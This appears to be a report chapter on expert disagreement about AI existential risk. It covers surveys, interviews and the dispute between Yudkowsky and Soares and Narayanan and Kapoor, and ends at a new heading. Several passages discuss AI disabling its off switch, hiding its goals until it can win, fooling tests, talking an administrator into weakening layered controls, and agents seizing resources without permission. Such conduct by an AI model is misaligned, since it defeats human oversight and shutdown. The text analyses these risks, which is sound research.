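Severin Field ran two small studies, a survey and a set of interviews, to find out why experts disagree. AI Impacts and the UCL team did not ask researchers to explain their answers. In the survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety research tended to be less worried. In the interviews, staff at frontier AI companies took the idea of runaway AI progress more seriously than academics did.

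### The survey of 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed people who had worked in machine learning for at least a year or had published a peer-reviewed paper. About one in ten of the 1,090 people invited replied. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. Most of the safety researchers came from ERA:AI, the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study. Probably only seven safety researchers rated the statements, because their average scores are all whole numbers divided by seven. The industry averages are consistent with a group of 14.

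Respondents said how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short passage about AI, and rated the statements again. To write the statements, Field used the AI model Claude to extract the main objections from researcher Vael Gates's 42 interviews with AI experts. In the survey, AGI meant AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

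The table gives the share who agreed with each statement before the reading, and each group's average score.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
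| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
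| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The most quoted figure is the 77% in the top row, which appears as 78% in the paper's abstract. Added to the 43% who thought catastrophic risks were overstated, it makes 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. These people may think public alarm has gone too far but still want their colleagues to take the subject seriously. The statement about concern also includes nothing about extinction or the likelihood of a catastrophe, so someone worried about terrorists using AI to design a virus could agree with it.

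When Field asked respondents to name the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, some gave opposite answers. One said it was the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, and another said it was the belief that a catastrophe is impossible. A third complained that people picture a rogue AI instead of slow harms that accumulate, such as fake news and growing inequality. This view is very close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative account.

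### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

People who thought the risks were overstated were also more likely to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that someone can always switch them off. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view of AI. The opposing view is that AI is an "uncontrollable agent". People who leaned toward it expected advanced systems to try to preserve themselves, in line with the argument from instrumental convergence, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. Views on when to build AGI followed the same pattern. Respondents who thought humanity should never build AGI rated the statement about turning AIs off 1.8 on average, compared with 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon.

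Field describes these as two distinct worldviews, but the analysis grouped statements rather than people. The same correlations would appear if most respondents were unsure and only a few leaned consistently one way or the other. Academics' average answers to the tool statements are close to the midpoint of 3, which could mean that academics are split into two opposing camps or that many are undecided. Bao, Calice and Brossard did group people, based on their answers to questions about risks and benefits, and the largest group expected a great deal of both.

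The distinction is still useful for understanding the arguments. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast. It traces the split over existential risk to beliefs about cause and effect, not to moral values. The two sides disagree about whether a system will do what its designers intended or behave in ways nobody designed. People can also combine parts of both views. Yann LeCun, for example, expected machines to outsmart people but thought people would still be able to switch them off.

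### How much the experts knew

Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety.

| Term | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI pursue what people intend | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Systems with different goals seeking the same means | 21% | 63% |
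| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

The abstract of Field's paper says that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but the table shows that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name. Experts also had gaps in their knowledge of machine learning itself. For example, 41% knew at most the name of Markov random fields, a standard kind of statistical model.

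A person can also understand an idea without knowing the technical term for it. Just over half of respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what "instrumental convergence" means. Since 63% were unfamiliar with the term, at least 14% of respondents must have expected these drives despite being unfamiliar with it.

People who knew the terms were more worried, but the link was weak, although Field calls it strong in the conclusion. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the answers.

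The gap was larger on whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. The seven safety researchers probably explain some of this gap, because their average of 1.29 is so low that none of them can have agreed. If 100 people answered and 23 of them knew the term, three or four of those 23 agreed. If the 23 included all seven safety researchers, then three or four of the other 16 agreed, or about 22%. Excluding the safety researchers would therefore reduce the gap from 26 points to about 19, but would leave only 16 people in the group that knew the term.

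### Would explaining the concepts raise concern?

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it, and that communication should therefore start with the basic concepts. If Field is right, sceptics who learn these concepts should become more worried.

Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random: Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, Bill Joy's older warning about new technologies, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic *Situational Awareness*, or a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change could have been due to chance. Respondents found Russell the most convincing. Some objected to predictions that simply extended a trend line.

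Field takes the small effect as a sign that the two worldviews resist new arguments, but the study may just have been too small. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 per passage, whereas Hoes and Gilardi needed thousands of participants to measure a shift of a quarter of a point. Reading a warning also differs from learning a concept, because a reader may learn from a neutral explanation but resist an author who is trying to persuade them.

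A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had a clearer effect. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the case for extinction and then discussed objections to it with the physicist Greg Kestin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Their average rose by 12 percentage points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

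This fits Field's suggestion, but there was no control group, Soares co-wrote the study, and people who had just heard a speaker warn of extinction may have felt some pressure to agree. The answers from before the talk fit less well, because prior knowledge did not predict people's initial estimates. If ignorance made people dismiss the danger, newcomers should have arrived less worried than everyone else, though perhaps the unworried ones did not attend.

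The 2023 AI Impacts survey is better evidence that knowledge and concern go together, because it was much larger. Grace and colleagues found a median extinction estimate of 9% among researchers who had thought more about the subject, and 5% among those who had thought little about it. But this doesn't show whether the thinking or the concern came first.

### Three explanations for the link

Field suggests that experts may dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe because they know little about it. A computer vision researcher who knows of the danger only from films about killer robots might change her mind after reading a technical paper on it.

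Some experts may also know little about AI safety because they already dismiss the risk. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to learn how to supervise it, so a sceptic who has considered the basic claim and rejected it may never learn the field's vocabulary.

A researcher's choice of field may instead affect both how well they know AI safety terms and how much they worry about AI. People who work on AI safety use these terms every day, and many chose the job because they were already worried. Engineers who improve a shop's sales forecasts don't need the terms, and their work gives them few reasons to think about machines that resist control.

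Field's survey doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because it measured knowledge and concern at the same time. An experiment could test whether ignorance causes dismissal. It would randomly assign researchers to either a neutral lesson on the safety concepts, including the best objections to them, or an equally long lesson on an unrelated topic in machine learning. The researchers would rate their concern immediately afterwards and six months later. If ignorance causes dismissal, those who took the safety lesson should end up more worried than the others.

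If opinions vary as widely as they did in Field's survey, each group would need about 360 people for an 80% chance of detecting a quarter-point difference. At Field's response rate, that means roughly 7,000 invitations, which is feasible given that AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people.

To test the other two explanations, researchers would have to follow doctoral students from the start of their training, before most of them know the terms. If dismissal causes ignorance, students who start out sceptical should learn less about safety over the next few years than equally uninformed students who start with an open mind. If the choice of field causes both dismissal and ignorance, knowledge and concern should be only weakly related among students working on the same subject.

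Even if the safety lesson did make people more worried, that wouldn't show they were right to worry, because a persuasive lesson can raise concern about a small danger as well as a large one.

### Interviews about AI that builds AI

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about a narrower subject, what happens when AI systems do AI research. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

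Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were mainly worried about speed. Eighteen thought it would make other dangers worse, for example by enabling AI to help someone build a biological weapon sooner. Seventeen feared that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it. Six worried that whoever automated research first could gain a permanent lead.

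These figures don't measure how common the worry is among AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found partly by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" and partly through specialist workshops and personal contacts. They also discussed this risk with participants at length before asking them to compare it with others. By contrast, only 2% of answers to the UCL team's open question mentioned advanced AI.

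Many of the interviewees also doubted that progress would keep accelerating. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, explains that they accepted AI can help improve AI, but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound. Suppose each new system doubles the speed of research. If the next improvement is no harder to find than the last, it takes half as long, the one after that takes a quarter as long, and progress gets faster and faster. But if each improvement is twice as hard to find as the one before, the pace stays the same.

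Sixteen of the 25 interviewees expressed some doubt about the explosive version, so at least 11 both had doubts and ranked automated research among the worst risks. Eleven interviewees mentioned a shortage of computing power as a possible limit. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. A computer can check whether a program runs, but even experienced scientists struggle to tell in advance which idea will transform a field.

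The interviewees disagreed about policy too. Some supported "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or companies if an AI system crossed them. Others thought such limits would be hard to define. A government could easily enforce a limit based on a test score, but the score might be a poor measure of whether AI was improving itself dangerously. Almost all the interviewees wanted companies to be more open about their progress. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on what companies would do with models that could speed up AI research, half expected them to keep the models for internal use, and only four expected a public release.

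### Company staff and academics

All the interviewees at frontier companies said they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and most saw a fairly clear path to automated research. Academics had often given the idea less thought and were more likely to expect major obstacles. There were exceptions, including a professor who saw nothing to stop AI from doing a doctoral student's work and a company researcher who expected gradual change.

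Company staff attributed their view to experience. One told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies had repeatedly seen AI do things sceptics had said it couldn't. They also said their leaders encouraged them to talk about the risks. Another company researcher thought an academic who did so might lose funding.

Academics described a culture that rewards criticism. "If you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough," one professor said. Another academic said anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". The more sceptical interviewees also pointed out that AI companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors.

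Some company staff also mentioned self-selection, since academics who strongly believe in the technology often leave to join the companies. If that is the main reason for the split, working at a company may not change anyone's mind. The four former employees could in principle help settle this, because they had seen the work from the inside but no longer depended on the companies for their pay. Their views on the path to automated research were mixed, but four people are too few to show much. Interviewing researchers just before they join a company and again a year later would be more informative.

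The split does not extend to industry as a whole either. In Field's earlier survey, industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Grace and colleagues found that the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both groups. Field and colleagues describe a difference specific to a handful of companies, which is more about how fast AI might improve than whether it will kill everyone. The difference may also be partly regional. A professor in China told them that people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away and that Chinese companies were more interested in making money from applications.

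Company staff have since made their concerns public, most visibly in a letter that more than 1,200 of them signed in July 2026.

### Why academics became cautious, and what changed

Vincent Conitzer, the AI academic who wrote *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* in November 2026, thinks the "AI winters" taught academics to emphasise rigorous results and leave predictions to others. Conitzer recalls seeing this at a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California, where the guests fell into three groups: people from technology companies, academics, and futurists. A woman there opened a conversation with Conitzer by asking when the intelligence explosion would happen. Conitzer was taken aback, but was writing about the same subject less than ten years later.

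The change came from what AI could already do. Conitzer asked an AI system, in a single prompt, to train the largest language model it could. It built a small one without further help and then found ways to improve it. The new model was far weaker than the system that made it, but the experiment showed how many of the steps AI can now carry out alone. Conitzer accepts that it doesn't show that AI can have radically new ideas. For decades, AI researchers had mostly learned that methods worked less well than they hoped. Recently, some methods have worked much better than anyone expected, so researchers can no longer safely assume that results will disappoint. Conitzer writes that the three groups from Asilomar are now harder to tell apart.

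Experts who agree that the subject is serious still disagree about what to do. In October 2026, Conitzer attended an event run by FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, and joined a working group on when it would make sense to let AI start improving itself. One member left because he couldn't imagine any reasonable set of conditions. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing security flaws in software to ensuring that an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

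Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so much because people were imagining different futures. Some pictured a more powerful version of today's AI, which would be better at hacking and proving theorems. Others pictured AI that ran its own factories and robots, or AI that understood the world in ways no human could follow. Better cybersecurity might be enough to contain an AI that was very good at hacking, but it would do little to help people supervise one whose reasoning they couldn't understand.

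## The technical dispute: "AI as Normal Technology" against "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Conitzer's working group disagreed because its members were imagining different kinds of AI. Two texts from 2025 describe these opposing views at length. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool like electricity or the internet, which will transform society over decades and which people can keep under control.

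The two texts contradict each other less directly than their titles suggest. "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" predicts what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, but gives no date. "AI as Normal Technology" describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. Someone could agree with them about the most likely future and still think the book's scenario had a 20% chance of happening.

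### The argument for extinction

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the book's main claim: by default, people who build superhuman AI lose control of it. The argument has four premises:

1. Training gives an AI system goals that nobody chose.
2. A capable system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and to stop people from interfering.
3. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
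4. Developers would get no second try, because nobody would survive the first failure.

The conclusion holds only if all four premises are true. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance of all four is about 41% (0.8⁴). At 50% each, it is about 6%. Yudkowsky and Soares treat every premise as close to certain, which is why they sound so different from researchers who find each one plausible.

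The difference in tone is also deliberate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, more moderate campaigners want to stay on good terms with universities, companies and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a blunt one.

### Does training produce goals nobody chose?

A language model is a very large set of numbers. During training, a program scores the model's output, adjusts the numbers slightly so that the next output will score better, and repeats this many times. Developers choose the data and the scoring method, but they don't write a goal into the numbers and can't yet reliably identify one by examining them.

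Many goals can produce the same high-scoring behaviour. If developers reward a chatbot for answers that users like, it might end up aiming for honesty, approval or the score itself. Nobody could tell these goals apart until an honest answer annoyed a user. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked sugary, high-energy food but produced people who drink artificially sweetened soda.

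The evidence from current models is awkward for this premise. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* points out that today's leading models learn from human text and behave much more like people than the early theorists expected. A chatbot asked for paperclips doesn't start converting the solar system into machinery for counting them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that a book with such a title should be full of evidence and isn't. (They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they write that their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.)

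Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that their theory also predicts good behaviour in familiar conditions, since a model that wanted approval would behave well while people were watching. This is a fair reply, but if good behaviour is no evidence against the premise, the evidence for it has to come mostly from bad behaviour. Experiments can avoid this problem by putting models in unfamiliar situations, as researchers did with the agent that ran to where a coin used to be. However, newer models can often recognise a test, so these experiments are becoming harder to interpret.

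### From a goal to a takeover

The second premise is instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. If it earns 1 point for delivering the coffee and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, its expected score is 0.90. If it can disable the switch by giving up 0.01 points, its expected score rises to 0.99. A robot that only maximises points will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death or dislike of people.

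Yann LeCun thinks this argument confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek power because they evolved as social animals competing for status and mates, not because they are intelligent. They argued that a machine wouldn't have this drive unless somebody built it in.

That argument answers the fear of a science fiction villain, but the coffee robot has no urge to dominate either. LeCun gave Russell a better answer in an online exchange the same year, arguing that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. If the designer subtracts 1 point for touching the switch, disabling it yields −0.01 and the robot leaves it alone. Russell's side can reply that the robot might lock the kitchen door instead, and that the designer would have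 to foresee every such trick. The designer can add a rule after each surprise if the robot is weak, but the list of rules may never be complete for a system cleverer than its designer.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more practical objection, which is that businesses don't put untested systems in charge of anything important. A system would have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone gave it control of a factory, and one that took its orders too literally would fail long before then. This argument works well against a clumsy system but less well against one that can tell it is being tested and behaves accordingly, and they accept that deception is the more serious worry.

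### Would a superintelligence win?

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's shorter statement of its case, starts from the claim that AI progress won't stop at the human level. In Go, AI took about a year to go from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of Go and surpassed every human player in three days. If AI progresses similarly in science, business and war, it would stay at the human level only briefly.

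The physicist Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, accepts that a misaligned superintelligence is possible but objects to treating the world as a chessboard, where a better player always finds a way to win. Building a machine civilisation means moving huge quantities of material across the globe, and preparing a worldwide attack in secret requires logistics that Kaveh considers impossible. Kaveh is responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI kills everyone in 2030. The objection is strong against that date but weaker against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, since a system that waited could pay people to build the factories.

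Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that capability is different from power. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and say people acquired most of theirs through tools. A model that can design a better missile does not have any missiles, and becomes dangerous when someone connects it to a weapons plant. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* identifies this distinction as the center of the dispute. People who expect a superintelligence assume that more capable models will be more powerful, so they concentrate on controlling the models. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that assumption and concentrate on the institutions that decide what a model may access.

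Their distinction is correct, but it protects people only as long as they keep the two apart. Companies already connect agents to email, payment systems and software because this makes the agents more useful. A firm that refuses may lose business to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues describe this competitive pressure in their account of gradual disempowerment.

### Is there only one try?

Engineers usually learn from failure. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause, and later aircraft are safer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method won't work for superintelligence, because a failure would leave nobody alive to investigate. In their view, however much developers experiment on systems too weak to defeat humanity, they can't be sure that their methods will work on the first system strong enough to do so.

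A review on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, says the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last question bears most directly on the fourth premise. If abilities grow gradually, a series of weaker systems will try to escape human control and fail, and developers will learn something from each failure. People will also have many almost equally capable systems to help with defence.

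Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a capable enough system won't rebel until it expects to win. The failures people see would come from less capable systems, and fixing them might teach developers little about a system that waits. This is the hardest part of the book to test, and the complaint about unfalsifiable stories is strongest here. The complaint is a reason to be less confident in the premise, but an untestable danger can still be real, and the complaint doesn't show that developers would get another chance.

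### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods, their development into products, and the adoption of those products. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, explains the distinction using the example of a law firm. A laboratory first releases a better model, which may be the quickest step. Someone then has to turn the model into a program that handles confidential contracts. The firm has to buy the program, check that its insurer allows it, and decide what work to give its junior lawyers.

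Radiology is the favourite example. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do the job better. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic still relies on its radiologists. The software did improve, but reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job.

Test scores can hide this gap. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which rewards remembering the law, a strength of language models. The exam tests little of the skill needed to handle a client with a messy problem. Narayanan makes the same point about the gap between a model and a useful product in his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*.

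Some people who build machine learning systems recognised their own experience in the essay. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) said it "validates what many of us have been feeling", that the pressing problems are careful deployment and the gap between benchmark scores and results in production. This is the reaction of only one reading group, but direct evidence of how practitioners outside the frontier companies received either text is rare.

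*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project forecasters who published *AI 2027*, denies that advanced AI will be slow to spread or that progress has strict speed limits. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes more but makes an arguably stronger objection. It says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that jobs will change slowly, but that this doesn't make AI normal. A dangerous system could appear inside one company's data centre before any hospital had adopted it. Slow diffusion gives society time to adjust to AI products, but it doesn't slow down a system that can be dangerous without being released as a product.

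### Control in layers

Narayanan and Kapoor want safety to depend on several ordinary protections at once, rather than on a model having the right goals. A summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and "least privilege", the rule in computer security that a program gets only the access its task requires. A bank's AI agent might be able to prepare a payment but not send it. A separate program would watch for unusual amounts, and an engineer could shut the agent down by a method that doesn't rely on the agent. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would soon approve things without reading them, or a less careful competitor would take over the market.

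If three layers of protection each miss one dangerous action in ten, and they fail independently, only one in a thousand gets past all three (0.1³). Independence is a reasonable assumption for ordinary accidents, but not for a clever adversary. If an AI could talk one administrator into changing the permissions, the alarms and the off switch, the three layers would protect no better than one, and one dangerous action in ten would get through.

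The two sides disagree about layered precautions because they disagree about what kind of system those precautions must hold back. Narayanan and Kapoor offer much more practical advice than the book does for the agents that banks and hospitals use today. But the book is about whether the same precautions would contain a system far smarter than the people who set them up.

### Resilience or a halt

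Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), after the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their economic argument but rejected their views on safety.

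"AI as Normal Technology" calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that haven't yet occurred, restricts people who aren't responsible for those harms, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons required inspectors, treaties and sometimes military force, and it was feasible only because bombs need enriched uranium. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the basic methods are public and openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. Keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation would therefore require rules that grew stricter every year, until governments were deciding what researchers could publish.

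"AI as Normal Technology" favors defenses like those used against earlier security threats. Software tools have been better than unaided humans at finding security flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. For biology, the paper proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since a would-be attacker needs equipment and practical skill as well as information. These measures would also help against attacks that don't involve AI.

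In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge two weaknesses in their position. Slow adoption by organisations doesn't protect against misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for it. Governments have also done little so far to build resilience, which they blame on a federal government that is bad at ordinary policymaking.

Kapoor and Narayanan are less convincing on bottlenecks. Training the largest models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips that very few companies can make, and supporters of a halt think controlling those chips could limit AI much as controlling uranium limits nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan reply, in effect, that chip controls would delay others from copying existing models by a few months. That would do little to keep last year's model from criminals. But Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent anyone from training a far more powerful model, and the speed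 of copying is less relevant to that goal.

Resilience also depends on somebody being left to recover. It is a good response to cyberattacks, and perhaps to engineered viruses, but it offers little against a superintelligence that has already defeated humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim otherwise, because they reject the usual conception of superintelligence.

### LeCun's case against language models

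LeCun also argues that language models are the wrong route to general intelligence. In talks from 2023 on, he has said that a system that writes one word at a time will drift into error. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake, an answer of 1,000 steps is correct 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and one of 5,000 steps less than 1% of the time. He adds that a machine can learn little from text alone about the physical world, which small children learn about mainly by looking and touching. He wants systems that predict the consequences of their actions and choose actions that satisfy objectives their designers have fixed.

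The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the system never detects a mistake. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The first version ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrected error, the chance of a flawless proof would have been about one in 36 million. The computer rejected bad steps, so errors did not accumulate. Claude later helped cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

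This is strong evidence against the claim that language models can't sustain long chains of reasoning. It doesn't settle LeCun's point about the physical world, where no program can verify that a robot's next move is right.

LeCun's two arguments also depend on each other more than he tends to admit. He expects superhuman AI to have a new, more controllable design, which is why he is confident that people will control it. If language models become superhuman first, he loses that reason for confidence.

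### What would settle it

Some of these disputes are about facts, and later observations could settle them. Others are about what words mean or how much risk is acceptable.

| Question | Kind of dispute | Evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares | Evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does training produce unintended goals? | Fact | Models that pass every test keep pursuing something else in real use | Developers correctly predict how new models will act in unfamiliar situations |
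| Do capable systems seek resources and resist shutdown? | Fact | They do so more often as they improve | Better training and narrower access make it rarer |
| Can there be a superintelligence? | Mostly definition | AI alone beats the best teams of people using AI | Such teams keep their lead |
| Would capability bring decisive power? | Fact | An AI gains money or computers that nobody granted it, and keeps them | Even very capable systems can't act without people's permission |
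| Would there be a second try? | Fact | Abilities jump suddenly, with little warning | Failures grow gradually and developers learn from them |
| Does AI spread slowly through high-stakes work? | Fact | Hospitals and armies hand over decisions within months | They take many years |
| Should governments halt development? | Acceptable risk | None that would settle it alone | None that would settle it alone |

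The dispute over superintelligence is partly about what the word means. Bensinger and colleagues define it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. Narayanan and Kapoor think it makes no sense to rank AI above people who are using AI, since people's intelligence has always included their tools. The two sides could watch the same system run a company and disagree about whether it was superintelligent. The useful question is what happens when AI can work without help from the people who use it.

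On acceptable risk, Narayanan and Kapoor put dangers in a separate "speculative" category when nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. AI Futures Project objects to giving these dangers lower priority. The two sides also fear different mistakes. A worldwide halt would needlessly delay AI's benefits and concentrate power in governments if AI is a normal technology, while failing to halt would kill everyone if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. So two people who both gave Yudkowsky and Soares's argument a 5% chance of being right could still disagree about a halt.

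### The evidence of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes a world with far more advanced AI than that of 2025, so the mathematics results don't contradict it, though they do count against anyone who expected AI to remain a clever assistant. The essay is more likely to be proved wrong on its prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. By July 2026, one model had matched the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. A tie doesn't refute the prediction, but AI would not have to improve much more to do so.

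AI's success in mathematics may not carry over to AI research, where ideas are harder to check. The proof checker Lean can reject a bad proof step almost immediately, but researchers may need to run an expensive experiment to find out that an idea about training is bad. If so, AI could keep astonishing mathematicians while speeding up AI research much less.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, Anthropic's share prospectus warned that the company "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Companies list things that might happen in a prospectus because investors can sue over omitted risks. The warning is therefore weaker than a forecast, but it would still be unusual for a normal technology.

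Evidence on adoption has so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. In their spring essay, they cite Thompson's observations that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. In November, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel told a conference that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (Vinsel 2026, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*). But national employment figures can miss changes in particular occupations, and a few years is a short time to judge a forecast about decades.

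The adoption figures hardly test the book, since Yudkowsky and Soares make no claim about how many offices will use AI before a disaster. The speed of automated AI research matters more to their argument, because an AI that could invent much better training methods might produce a sudden jump in ability.

### What the authors have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor have defended their thesis and clarified its limits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they cautioned that people who came to agree with them after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 might not have understood the argument. The thesis never depended on one model being weak, and by the same reasoning, one very strong model doesn't refute it. They also wrote that opposing worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them. This candid admission exposes them to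 the charge that Barnett and colleagues bring against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the machine learning conference ICML, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. An earlier article from O'Reilly presents a firmer view, in which recursive self-improvement would follow the usual pattern. The new condition is a substantial concession, because many of his opponents expect such a discontinuity. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

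In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) to announce a research organisation that will study, among other things, the prospects of recursive self-improvement. They now describe advanced AI as transformative and alignment as one of several defences, with resilience at the centre. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

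Yudkowsky and Soares have not softened their position since the book came out. A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) listed the growth of AI hacking ability and the summer's incidents in which agents sought resources and internet access without permission. Those incidents fit the second premise better than critics of the coffee robot might have expected. They fit the third less well, since the agents didn't keep what they had gained. In October, Soares said it was more likely than not that humanity doesn't have ten years left, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) [US retirement account] in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

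## "Pacing the Frontier": the July 2026 letter by AI company staff

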